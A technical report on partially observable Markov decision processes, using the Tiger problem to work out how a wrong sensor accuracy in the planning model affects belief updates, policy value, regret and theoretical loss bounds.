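# How planned policies perform when their sensor model is wrong

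## Planning with noisy sensors: the basic ideas

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which the decision-maker, or agent, cannot see the true state of the world. At each step, the agent takes an action, which may change the state and brings a reward or a penalty. It then receives an observation that carries some information about the state but may be wrong. The model developed in operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presented it to artificial intelligence researchers, opening with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) uses machine maintenance and bridge inspection as its classic cases. In both, an inspection costs money because the machine must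 stop or the bridge must close, and it can still miss a flaw. More recent uses include aircraft collision avoidance and planetary rovers, which *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites as systems whose sensors may not match the design assumptions.

Solving a POMDP means computing a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. The computation takes the sensors' error rates as given. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) states the usual premise that the world model is complete and correct. When the model is wrong, a policy that is optimal under it can lose much of its value.

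### The parts of the model

A POMDP consists of sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The observation function O(s′, a, o), or observation model, gives the probability of observation o when the agent has taken action a and the world has reached state s′. For each action and resulting state, the probabilities of all possible observations sum to one.

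Spaan illustrates the observation model with two states and two observations. A sensor that is correct 80% of the time produces observation 1 with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and observation 2 with these probabilities reversed. If both states always produce observation 1, the sensor reveals nothing about the state. The model gives the probability of each observation given the state, and the agent has to work out the probability of each state given the observation.

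In a POMDP, the probability of an observation depends only on the state and the action. Because it depends on the action, looking, listening and asking need no separate category; they are ordinary actions with informative observations. Pineau and colleagues define the observation probabilities as constant over time, and given the state and the action, earlier observations do not affect the next one. Both conditions are easy to overlook, and a real sensor can violate either.

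The planning model is the POMDP, with its assumed observation model, used to compute or train the policy. The true model is the POMDP in which the policy runs. Observation probabilities may differ between the two. For a sensor that names a state, accuracy is the probability that a report is correct, and the assumed accuracy may differ from the true accuracy.

### From observations to beliefs

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation can do badly. In an example that Spaan takes from earlier work, two states look identical, but a different action earns a reward in each, and the other action brings an equal penalty. An agent without memory that always takes the same action is rewarded at most once and then penalized at every step. If it instead picks between the actions at random with equal probability, it earns zero on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate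 between the two and earn the reward at every step except possibly the first.

Storing the whole history would work, but the history grows without limit. The standard summary is the belief b, a probability distribution over the states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) weights each state by the probability of getting the observation there, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Kaelbling and colleagues work an example with four cells in a row, the third of which is the goal. The robot can tell only whether it is at the goal, and it starts with a belief of one third in each of the other cells. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise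 takes it west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is. The predicted probabilities are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot then observes that it is not at the goal. This sets the third probability to zero, and dividing the others by their sum, 0.667, gives a new belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

When the agent's model is correct, its belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history could improve its choices. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that expected rewards computed from the belief are the true expected rewards because the agent updates its belief with the correct transition and observation probabilities. In an earlier paper, *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman add that such an agent cannot delude itself into believing that it is in a good state. An agent with a wrong observation model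 can.

### The Tiger problem

The standard small example, Tiger, has two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely at the start. The agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a report, "tiger left" or "tiger right", that is correct with probability 0.85. Opening the safe door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After the agent opens either door, the tiger moves to a random door and the problem restarts; the observation that follows an opening is pure noise. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, uses Tiger as a running example because it is simple, though it lacks the dynamics of most robot tasks. This simplicity is useful for studying sensor error because a single number, the probability of a correct report,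 describes the whole sensor.

Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step drops out of the update and only the reports matter. One report of "left" changes the belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second report of "left" raises the probability of "left" to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225) = 0.970. A report of "right" would have returned it to 0.5. Each report multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor, 0.85 / 0.15 or about 5.67, so the belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of reports for one door minus the number for the other. Ten reports of "left" and eight of "right" leave the agent as confident as two of "left" and none of "right".

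In *Convex Is Back*, Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025) show that if only the next step counted, opening a door would be better than listening once the probability that the tiger is behind it fell below 0.1. At a lead of one, that probability is 0.15 and opening loses 6.5 on average. At a lead of two, it is 0.03 and opening gains about 6.7.

### Value and discounting

Because the game continues after each step, the usual measure of a policy is its value, the expected total of discounted rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give an equivalent interpretation in which the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and the agent maximises the total reward it collects until then. With γ = 0.95, a run lasts 20 steps on average. Tiger values from different papers are not directly comparable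 because the厂discount factors differ. Koutas and colleagues use 0.9, while Hoey and Poupart, in *Solving POMDPs with Continuous or Large Discrete Observation Spaces*, use 0.75 for a variant with continuous sound readings. All Tiger values marked as own calculation use 0.95.

Two extreme sensors give a scale for policy values. With an accuracy of 0.5, the agent can do no better than listen forever, for a value of −1 / (1 − γ), or −20. With perfect hearing, it listens once, opens the safe door and repeats, for a value of (10γ − 1) / (1 − γ²), or 87.2. The formulas come from Koutas and colleagues, and the two values were calculated for this report.

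### Two ways to write down a policy

The first form of a policy starts from conditional plans, each of which specifies an action to take now and another plan for each observation that might follow. A plan's value is a list of numbers, called an alpha vector, that gives the amount the plan would earn in each possible state. An agent that is unsure of the state weights these numbers by its belief, so each plan's value is a linear function of the belief. The agent follows the plan with the highest value at its current belief. The upper edge of these lines is convex. It is high at the ends, where the agent is nearly certain of the state, and lower in the middle.

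The table shows three plans for Tiger, to the nearest tenth (own calculation). Two more are their mirror images for the right-hand side.

| Plan | Tiger is left | Tiger is right | Belief in "left" 0.5 | Belief 0.85 | Belief 0.970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, as at a lead of zero | 19.4 | 19.4 | **19.4** | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Listen, as at a lead of one for left | 24.7 | 3.0 | 13.9 | **21.4** | 24.0 |
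| Open the right-hand door | 28.4 | −81.6 | −26.6 | 11.9 | **25.1** |

The highest entry in each of the last three columns marks the plan to follow. The agent listens at a lead of zero or one and opens at a lead of two. A lead of two gives a belief of 0.970, only slightly above the belief of about 0.960 (own calculation) at which opening becomes the best choice in the long run. This threshold is stricter than the one-step threshold of 0.9 because the penalty for listening once more is small compared with the penalty for meeting the tiger.

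A finite-state controller expresses a policy as a graph in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. Cassandra and colleagues found a five-node graph for Tiger. Three nodes listen, at leads of one for the left, zero, and one for the right, and the other two open a door. While running, the agent tracks its current node and needs no belief. Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, built his method on this form because it makes a policy easy to evaluate. Each pair of node and state has one linear equation, which sets its value equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the pairs that can follow. For the node at a lead of one for the left, with the tiger on the left, the equation is −1 + 0.95 × (0.85 × 28.4 + 0.15 × 19.4) = 24.7. Solving all the equations gives the policy a value of 19.37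 from the start. Opening a door at a lead of one would give −73.6, and waiting for a lead of three would give 16.3 (own calculation).

Hansen points out that some POMDPs have no optimal controller of finite size. When one does exist, its size can depend heavily on the sensor. In the Tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. With a listening accuracy of 0.85, it must hear the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 0.65, the required difference rose to five.

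An agent with alpha vectors needs the observation model to compute the vectors and again to update its belief at every step. A controller needs the model only during planning. After that, the assumed accuracy still affects the agent's actions through the structure of the graph, which determines how many reports must agree before the agent opens a door.

### How an observation model can be wrong

The simplest error is stating the sensor's accuracy as too high or too low. Delecki, Wray and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* by planning for the Tiger problem with an accuracy of 0.85 and running the policies at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Kraske and colleagues mention that such errors can come from parameters that designers tune by hand or fit to data, and from perception systems whose calibration is hard to determine.

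An error may also differ by state. Suppose that the tiger is harder to hear behind the left-hand door, so that reports are correct with probability 0.7 when it is there and 0.85 when it is on the right. Reports for opposite doors then no longer cancel out. After one of each, the correct belief in "left" is 0.62, not 0.5 (own calculation), so an agent that counts the lead is using the wrong summary of its evidence. Many sensors are more accurate in some states than in others. Koutas and colleagues also study a problem in which a robot judges rocks from afar, with an accuracy that is 1 beside the rock and falls towards 0.5 with distance. They train policies with that sensor and then run them with sensors of constant accuracy.

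Sensors also change over time. A camera may slip out of calibration or a thermometer may be damaged, so a model that was right on the first day can be wrong a year later. Kraske and colleagues call errors "sticky" if they stay fixed for each state and action, and "non-sticky" if they can vary with the history of the run. Drift is non-sticky, since no single corrected table of probabilities would describe it.

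Correlated reports are harder to notice. Hoey and Poupart give the example of a robot with one sonar pointing forwards and another to the side, whose readings are independent once the robot's location and the map are known. Successive reports in Tiger must likewise be independent once the tiger's location is known. If an echo made every report repeat the first one until a door opened, each report would still be correct 85% of the time, so checking the accuracy of single reports would not reveal the problem. But two agreeing reports would also be correct only 85% of the time, while the agent's belief would be 0.970.

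### Drop and regret

Two quantities measure the damage from a wrong sensor model. The drop is a policy's value in the planning model minus its value in the true model, which is how far its results fall short of the forecast. The regret is the best value any policy could achieve in the true model minus the value this policy achieves there. Regret is never negative, but the drop can be if the sensor is better than assumed.

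For a policy that is optimal in the planning model, the two are related by simple arithmetic:

drop = (best value in the planning model − best value in the true model) + regret

The part in brackets is the loss from having a worse sensor, which better planning cannot recover. In Tiger, if the assumed accuracy is 0.85 and the true accuracy is 0.5, this loss is 19.37 − (−20) = 39.37 (own calculation). A large drop is therefore weak evidence that the policy is bad.

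Regret is a fairer measure than the drop, but it is harder to compute. The drop only requires evaluating the policy in both models, whereas regret requires an optimal solution of the true model, and Pineau and colleagues report that exact solutions are infeasible beyond a few dozen states. Comparing two policies in the same true model avoids this problem because the unknown best value cancels, so the gap between their values equals the gap between their regrets.

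## How a wrong sensor model leads to wrong actions

Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent that acts on a belief into a state estimator, which computes a new belief from the last action and observation, and a policy, which chooses an action based on that belief. The assumed observation model affects the policy during planning and the state estimator after every observation. Kaelbling and colleagues claim optimal behaviour only when an optimal policy over beliefs is combined with a correct state estimator. When the sensor model is wrong, the right repair depends on which part causes the harm. In the Tiger problem, this can be worked out exactly. Tiger figures without a named source were calculated for this report.

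### Two routes from the sensor model to the action

The first way a wrong sensor model leads to wrong actions is through the belief update. Suppose the assumed accuracy is 0.85 and the true accuracy is 0.75. For each report of "left", the agent multiplies its odds by 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67, when the correct factor is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Its arithmetic is correct, but it gives each report too much weight because it assumes a more accurate sensor. After two reports of "left", it puts the odds at 32 to 1, a belief of 0.970, while the evidence supports odds of 9 to 1, a belief of 0.900.

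The second way a wrong sensor model leads to wrong actions is through the plan. To decide whether a belief of 0.95 is high enough to open a door, the planner has to forecast how one more report would change that belief. The report would probably settle the matter if the sensor is good, but change little if it is poor. The planner also needs the value of the game that starts after the door opens, which again depends on the sensor. These forecasts determine the commitment point, the belief at which the agent stops listening and opens a door. For an assumed accuracy of 0.85, it is about 0.960.

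Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, distinguish two settings in which an approximate model can lead to wrong actions. In the first, which they call policy transfer, the controller knows the true model and computes its beliefs correctly, but applies a policy designed for the approximate model. In the second, the misspecified setting, it also computes its beliefs with the approximate model, so the error affects both its beliefs and its policy. They describe the misspecified setting as the implementable one, for example when the only model available was fitted to data. A robot with a badly calibrated sensor is usually in this setting too, because its designers would have planned with the true model if they had known it.

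When sensor readings are continuous, a plan can contain cut-offs that depend on the assumed noise. In Hoey and Poupart's variant of Tiger, the doors stand at positions −1 and 1, and a microphone array reports the tiger's position with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.965. At one step, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. It then opens the right-hand door if the next reading is below 0.28, opens the left-hand door if it is above 1.33, and listens again if it is in between. These cut-offs are right only for that noise level. If the tiger is actually on the right, the reading falls below 0.28 with probability 0.23, and the agent opens the tiger's door. If the true standard deviation were 1.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.75 in the two-report version, the agent would make this mistake with probability 0.31 (own calculation).

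If the planning model gives an observation zero probability and the true sensor produces it anyway, the belief can't be updated, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero. A controller can also lack an action for such an observation. Kraske and colleagues define their controllers only for observations that can occur under the planning model because, they argue, designers specify actions only for those and many solvers ignore the rest. It is therefore much safer to plan with a small assumed error rate than to assume the sensor makes no errors.

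### The value of a policy under any true accuracy

In *Sensitivity Analysis of POMDP Value Functions*, Ross, Izadi and colleagues measure the effect of the error without tracking both the agent's belief and the correct one. They consider an agent that uses an approximate model both to plan and to update its belief, and they note that its behaviour amounts to a conditional plan. That plan already includes the actions the agent's wrong beliefs would lead it to take, so they only need to evaluate it in the true model.

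In Tiger, the agent's belief depends only on the lead, whatever accuracy it assumes, so it listens until the lead reaches some number d and then opens the other door. The assumed accuracy affects the plan only through d. The plan's value depends on d and the true accuracy p. The probability of a false report is q = 1 − p.

Call the stretch from one reset to the next opening a game. Define u as the discounted chance that a game ends at the safe door: for every possible number of reports t, multiply γᵗ by the probability that the agent opens the safe door after exactly t reports, and add up. Define w in the same way for the tiger's door. Both follow from a random walk. Let k be the number of correct reports minus the number of false ones. It starts at zero, rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability q. The game ends at the safe door if k reaches d and at the tiger's door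 if it reaches −d. Write h(k) for the discounted chance of a safe ending from position k. One more report costs one factor of γ, so

h(k) = γ [p h(k + 1) + q h(k − 1)], with h(d) = 1 and h(−d) = 0.

Powers of a fixed number solve equations of this kind. Putting h(k) = rᵏ gives γp r² − r + γq = 0, which has the two roots

r₁, r₂ = (1 ± √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2γp).

The general solution is A r₁ᵏ + B r₂ᵏ, and the two end conditions fix A and B. At the start k is zero, so u = A + B, and after cancellation

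u = 1 / (r₁ᵈ + r₂ᵈ).

We can get w from u. Reversing every report in a sequence that ends at the safe door gives a sequence of the same length that ends at the tiger's door. The original sequence has d more correct reports than false ones and the reversed sequence has d fewer, so the reversed sequence is (q/p)ᵈ times as likely as the original. This holds for every such sequence, so w = (q/p)ᵈ u.

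The rest is bookkeeping. A game of t reports costs 1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵗ) / (1 − γ) in listening. The average of γᵗ is u + w, since every game ends at one door or the other, so the average listening cost is (1 − u − w) / (1 − γ). The opening contributes 10u − 100w. One step after it the same game starts afresh, worth the same value V, which contributes γ(u + w)V. Collecting the terms in V gives

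V = [10u − 100w − (1 − u − w) / (1 − γ)] / [1 − γ(u + w)].

For an accuracy of 0.85 and a lead of two, u is 0.847 and w is 0.026. The numerator is 8.470 − 2.638 − 2.533 = 3.299 and the denominator is 0.1703, so V = 19.37. The linear equations for the five-node controller gave the same value earlier.

| True accuracy | Value if the agent opens at a lead of 2 | Value if it opens at a lead of 3 | Best lead | Value at the best lead |
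|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −108.6 | −47.8 | 8 | −17.8 |
| 0.70 | −45.7 | −12.7 | 4 | −7.7 |
| 0.75 | −20.0 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 9.0 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 0.85 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 2 | 19.4 |
| 0.90 | 33.1 | 22.0 | 2 | 33.1 |

The second column shows the values for an agent that always assumes an accuracy of 0.85, whatever its sensor's true accuracy. These values fall steeply as the true accuracy decreases. At a true accuracy of 0.60, the agent opens the tiger's door in 31% of its games, though it calculates that it will do so in 3%. Its value drops by 128.0, of which 37.2 comes from the poorer sensor and 90.8 is regret.

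The best lead grows quickly as the sensor gets worse. In the first paper on Tiger, Cassandra and colleagues also found that less reliable listening led to strategies with more listening. Kaelbling and colleagues found a lead of five at an accuracy of 0.65, where the formula's results for leads of five and six are within 0.1 of each other.

In the table, an agent that opens a door at a lead of two has a value of −20 when the true accuracy is 0.75, the same as an agent that never opens a door. At a lead of two the correct belief is 9/10, so opening yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, and listening also yields −1. The agent therefore loses one point per step on average, whichever action it takes. Below 0.75, opening loses more on average than listening, and the agent would do better never to open a door.

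### Overrating and underrating a sensor

Overestimating the sensor's accuracy loses much more reward than underestimating it by the same amount. An agent that assumes an accuracy of 0.85 when it is really 0.75 gets −20.0 when it could have got −0.5, a regret of 19.5. An agent that assumes 0.75 when the accuracy is really 0.85 waits for a lead of three and gets 16.3 instead of a possible 19.4, a regret of 3.1.

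With larger errors, overestimating the sensor's accuracy is still worse than underestimating it, but underestimating it now also causes a substantial loss. Assuming an accuracy of 0.85 when the true value is 0.60 gives a regret of 90.8. Assuming 0.60 when the true value is 0.85 makes the agent wait for a lead of eight observations when two would be enough, which gives a return of −6.6 and a regret of 26.0.

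In Tiger, an agent that underrates its sensor can lose only a limited amount. Opening a door is never worthwhile below a belief of 0.9, because its expected immediate reward is then lower than that of listening, and it also discards the evidence gathered so far. The agent therefore opens only when its own belief is at least 0.9, and the correct belief is higher still because the sensor is better than the agent assumes. On average, its openings are at least as good as listening, so its value cannot fall below −20. This limit does not apply to an agent that overrates its sensor. If the reports were pure noise, opening at a lead of two would have a value of −185.4.

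Whether it is worse to trust the sensor too much or too little depends on whether acting too early or too late loses more reward. In Tiger, trusting it too much is worse when the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100, but lowering the penalty to 20 reverses this. With the lower penalty, it is best to open a door after a single report if the sensor's accuracy is 0.85, and after one door leads by two reports if the accuracy is 0.75. Assuming 0.85 when the truth is 0.75 then loses only 1.8 in reward, because opening too early does little harm. Assuming 0.75 when the truth is 0.85 loses 11.6, because the agent keeps listening when it could be collecting rewards. A designer can often tell which error is worse from the rewards before running any calculation.

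### Repairing the belief update alone

The formula measures the combined effect of the two routes. To separate them, we can give the agent the correct sensor model for its belief update while keeping its original plan, with the commitment point of 0.960. This is the policy-transfer setting of Demirci and colleagues. The correct odds at a lead of d are (p/q)ᵈ, so we can calculate the lead at which the repaired agent opens.

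| True accuracy | Correct belief at a lead of 2 | First lead at which the correct belief passes 0.960 | Correct belief there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 8 | 0.962 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 4 | 0.967 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 3 | 0.964 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 3 | 0.985 |
| 0.85 | 0.970 | 2 | 0.970 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 2 | 0.988 |

The third column matches the best leads at every accuracy. The repaired agent has no regret in these six cases, even though its policy was planned with the wrong sensor model, so the whole loss in these cases comes from the belief update.

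The opposite repair confirms this. If we recompute the plan for a true accuracy of 0.75 but leave the update at 0.85, the commitment point only moves from 0.960 to 0.961. After two agreeing reports, the agent still arrives at the wrong belief, 0.970, so it opens and gets −20.

The commitment point moves so little because it depends mainly on the rewards. The agent weighs a possible gain of 10 against a possible loss of 100 and a small penalty for listening, and none of these depends on the sensor. The lead also changes in whole steps, so small shifts in the commitment point usually make no difference. With a very poor sensor, at an accuracy of 0.55, the repaired agent waits for a lead of 16 when 14 would be best, because further listening is worth less than the value built into the old plan. The resulting loss is 0.03.

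A correct belief update is not always enough when the plan was made with the wrong sensor model. In Tiger, the agent can gather evidence only by listening, so the plan decides only when to stop. Suppose the agent can also look, which gives a reward of −9 and reveals for certain where the tiger is. In the planning model, where listening is 0.85 accurate, looking and then opening the safe door is worth 18.0 from any belief. The ordinary policy is worth at least 19.4 from any belief, so the plan never looks. If the true accuracy of listening is 0.60, the best policy is to look every time, which is worth 5.1. The agent with the repaired update has correct beliefs but still follows the old plan. It listens until one side has eight more reports than the other and gets −17.8, a regret of 22.9.

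The same can happen wherever the plan chooses among sources of evidence, or among routes and positions with better or worse views. A robot following a plan made for a good camera will not take the detour that a poor camera requires, and interpreting its images correctly afterwards cannot make up for a view it never had. Correcting the update still helps a great deal in the example with the look, since an agent with both faults would get −108.6. But this recovers only the loss from misreading evidence, so the loss from seeking the wrong evidence remains.

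Whether the partial repair is possible depends on the form of the policy. An agent that stores alpha vectors and updates a belief can use a new observation model in the update without replanning. A finite-state controller has no belief to correct, so it can't be repaired this way. The controller for an assumed accuracy of 0.85 opens a door after two agreeing reports from its starting node, and making it wait for three requires building a different graph.

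### What makes a problem sensitive

An error in an agent's belief causes a loss only if it makes a different plan look best, which Poupart and Boutilier (2013) call plan switching in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*. The loss is the difference in value between the two plans at the belief the agent should have had. The paper studies agents that deliberately simplify their beliefs to save computation, but its analysis also applies to beliefs that are wrong for other reasons.

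Poupart and Boutilier give the example of two parts stamped by the same machine. If the machine is faulty, both parts are probably bad, so a belief that treats the two faults as independent is badly wrong. But if later decisions about each part don't depend on the other, the error never changes a decision. A very small error, however, can have severe consequences when the belief is near the boundary between two plans. Poupart and Boutilier conclude that one should judge an approximate belief by how much it worsens decisions, not by its distance from the true belief.

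Tiger shows both cases in a single game. If the agent assumes an accuracy of 0.85 when the true accuracy is 0.75, its belief after the first report is 0.85 when it should be 0.75. This gap of 0.10 has no effect, because listening is right at either belief. After a second agreeing report, the gap shrinks to 0.07, but the two beliefs lie on opposite sides of the commitment point, so the agent opens a door when it should listen.

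Premature openings account for all of the regret. At the correct belief of 0.900, listening and then continuing with the best policy for the true sensor is worth 2.88, while opening a door is worth −1.47, so each premature opening loses 4.35. The expected number of openings, with each weighted by its discount, is 4.49. Multiplying this by the loss per opening gives 19.5, the regret found above. The regret is this large because the agent never learns that its sensor is worse than it assumes, and so repeats the mistake in every game.

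#### Margins between acting and waiting

The amount of sensor error needed to change the agent's action depends on how close its beliefs come to a boundary between actions. In Tiger, a lead of two remains the best choice for every true accuracy from about 0.83 to 0.96, so a wrong assumption within this range does no harm. An agent that assumes 0.90 when the true accuracy is 0.85 scores 13.8 below its forecast, but its regret is zero because it still opens doors at the right times.

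The usual assumption of 0.85 is close to the lower end of this range. A lead of three becomes better if the sensor is only two or three percentage points less accurate than assumed, but the sensor could be ten points more accurate before the best lead changed. Finding these margins requires knowing, as well as the assumed accuracy, which beliefs the agent reaches and how far they are from the point where its action would change. Kraske and colleagues ask how much the sensor can deviate before the value of any given policy falls below an acceptable level.

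#### Costly actions that cannot be undone

Switching to a wrong action loses a lot of reward when that action carries a large penalty and the agent cannot undo it. In Tiger, the penalty for opening the wrong door is immediate, and the problem then resets, which erases the evidence that might have corrected the mistake. When the tiger's penalty was cut to 20, the regret from overrating the sensor by ten points fell from 19.5 to 1.8, although the agent misread its reports by the same factor. Cassandra and colleagues also report that milder consequences lead to strategies in which the agent listens only once, and eventually not at all. Errors in the sensor model do not affect an agent that never listens, because it does not use the sensor.

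By contrast, a wrong turn in a corridor adds only a few steps, and the agent may correct it after the next few observations. Much the same misreading can therefore be fatal in one problem and hardly noticeable in another.

#### Evidence that accumulates

In Tiger, the state stays fixed while the agent listens, so every report is evidence about the same state and the errors in weighing the reports multiply. If the agent uses a factor of 5.67 per report when the correct factor is 3, its odds become too high by a further factor of 1.89 for each report by which one side leads the other. The odds are too high by a factor of 6.7 after three agreeing reports and by a factor of 24 after five.

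When the state keeps changing, old observations have less effect on the current belief, and so do the errors made in interpreting them. Spaan illustrates this with a robot in a circular corridor with three identical doors. Its sensor tells door from corridor correctly 90% of the time, but the robot is never sure how far it has moved. Its belief about its position sharpens after it sees a door twice, then spreads out again after it moves once more and sees plain corridor. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) gives a formal bound. Under its assumptions, the error in the current belief is at most a constant times a weighted sum of the model errors at all earlier steps, with weights that shrink by a fixed factor for each step back in time.

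The same effect appears in Tiger if the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each report and the agent knows this. An agent that assumes an accuracy of 0.85 when the true accuracy is 0.75 still overstates its odds. But in an unbroken run of reports for one door, it never overstates them by more than a factor of three, however long the run, because it discounts earlier reports to allow for the tiger having moved.

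This fading requires a world that changes enough, so it isn't guaranteed. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) splits the error of a single belief update into a part from the wrong observation model, a part from the wrong transition model, and a part carried over from the previous belief. The carried-over part may grow, because a Bayesian update can push two beliefs further apart even when both use the same, correct model. In Tiger, for example, suppose an agent has reached a belief of 0.970 where 0.900 was correct, and someone then corrects its sensor model to 0.75. If the next report contradicts the earlier ones, the agent's belief falls to 0.915 and the correct belief falls to 0.75. The gap has grown from 0.07 to 0.16, although the agent processed the last report correctly. Correcting the sensor model halfway through a game therefore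 doesn't undo the earlier misreadings. In Tiger, their effect lasts until the agent opens a door, and it may determine which door the agent opens.

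## What theory guarantees about the loss

Tiger is small enough that a formula gives the exact regret. In a larger problem, the designer has no such formula and may know only roughly how far the assumed sensor is from the real one. That is enough to use a theoretical bound, which limits the policy's loss as long as the planning model lies within a stated distance of the true model. As before, Tiger figures without a named source are this report's own calculations.

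### A bound for any policy

Ross and colleagues prove a bound for an agent that both plans and updates its belief with the wrong model. Let P(s′, o) be the probability that, after action a in state s, the world moves to s′ and the agent observes o. It is the product T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o), and P̂(s′, o) is the same product in the planning model. Adding up |P − P̂| over all next states and observations gives the L1 distance between the models for that state and action, which is 0 if they agree and never more than 2. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If the planning model has the right rewards, and no reward is larger than Rmax in absolute size, then from any starting belief

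regret ≤ 2γ Rmax ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof compares the value of one conditional plan in the two models. Let α(s) be its value from state s in the true model and α̂(s) its value in the planning model. Each is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the plan that follows, α′ or α̂′. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

α(s) − α̂(s) = γ Σ P (α′ − α̂′) + γ Σ (P − P̂) α̂′,

with both sums running over next states and observations. Let D be the largest gap between the two values for any plan and any state. The sum with α′ − α̂′ is an average of such gaps one step later, so it contributes at most γD. The other sum applies the error in the probabilities to the value of everything that comes afterwards. No plan is worth more than Rmax / (1 − γ) in absolute size, so this sum contributes at most γε Rmax / (1 − γ). Hence D ≤ γD + γε Rmax / (1 − γ), and solving for D gives D ≤ γε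 Rmax / (1 − γ)².

The bound on the loss contains two factors of 1 / (1 − γ). One is there because a single misjudged observation may put all of the agent's future reward at risk. The other is there because the model is wrong again at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, each factor is 20, so together they multiply the error by 400.

The factor of 2 in the bound comes from the choice between plans. The planner picks a plan whose value in the planning model is at least as high as that of the truly best plan. That model may overestimate the chosen plan's value by up to D and underestimate the best plan's by up to D, so their true values can differ by at most 2D. The bound needs no separate term for wrong beliefs, because the proof compares whole conditional plans.

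In Tiger with an assumed accuracy of 0.85 and a true accuracy of 0.75, a correct report is 0.1 less likely than assumed and a false one 0.1 more likely, so ε is 0.2. The largest reward in absolute size is 100, which would total 2,000 over the run if received at every step. The loss from the error can then reach 0.95 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 380 at each step and 7,600 over the run, and doubling this gives a bound of 15,200. The actual regret is 19.5, and the loss could not exceed 2,200, the difference between finding the reward at every step (200) and meeting the tiger at every step (−2,000).

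### Where the slack comes from, and what the bound is good for

Ross and colleagues' bound improves on the worst case that follows from the size of the rewards alone only when errors are small, though they describe it as much tighter. If rewards range from −Rmax to Rmax, no policy can lose more than 2Rmax / (1 − γ), and the bound is lower than this only when ε is below (1 − γ) / γ. Roughly, the error per step has to be smaller than one divided by the length of the run. In Tiger, the designer would have to know the accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points for the bound to improve on that worst case.

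The bound is loose largely because the proof allows for future values as large as 2,000, and no single report in Tiger can change the future value by that much. For the five-node controller, the largest swing occurs at a lead of one for the left when the tiger is on the right. A correct report returns the agent to a lead of zero, worth 19.4, and a false one sends it to the tiger's door, worth −81.6. Replacing the general maximum in the proof with this swing of 101 limits each step's contribution to 0.95 × 0.1 × 101 = 9.6 and the total drop to 192. The actual drop is 39.4. This version needs only the alpha vectors, which the planner has already computed, but it limits the drop and not the regret.

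The doubling also makes the bound looser. The proof allows for a planning model whose forecast is too high for the chosen plan and too low for the better one. An overrated sensor makes both forecasts too high, so the errors partly cancel. In Tiger, the forecast is too high by 39.4 for opening at a lead of two and by 16.8 for opening at a lead of three, a difference of 22.6. Subtracting the 3.1 by which a lead of two was ahead in the planning model gives the regret of 19.5.

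Even so, the bound proves that regret goes to zero with the model error in any finite problem with bounded rewards and γ below 1. Regret cannot jump as the assumed accuracy changes, even where the agent's action switches abruptly. The bound halves when the model error halves, and roughly quadruples when the expected length of the run doubles.

Ross and colleagues suggest combining the bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an observed frequency can stray from the true probability, to calculate what a given amount of data guarantees about the loss. Bringing the Tiger bound down to 100, which is still a weak guarantee, requires knowing the sensor's accuracy to within 0.07 percentage points. For 95% confidence, this takes about 4.3 million reports labelled with the tiger's true location, which is more data than most designers would collect for such a guarantee.

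The bound on ε also depends on how the designer states the error. If each observation probability is off by at most β, and the transition model is right, then ε is at most β times the number of possible observations. For a camera with thousands of possible readings, even a small β brings this bound to 2, the maximum value of ε. If each probability is off by at most a fraction β of its true value, ε is at most β, however many observations there are. The fractional form can also give the looser bound. In Tiger, the assumed rate of false reports, 0.15, is 40% below the true rate of 0.25, so the fractional form gives a bound of 0.4, while the exact value of ε is 0.2.

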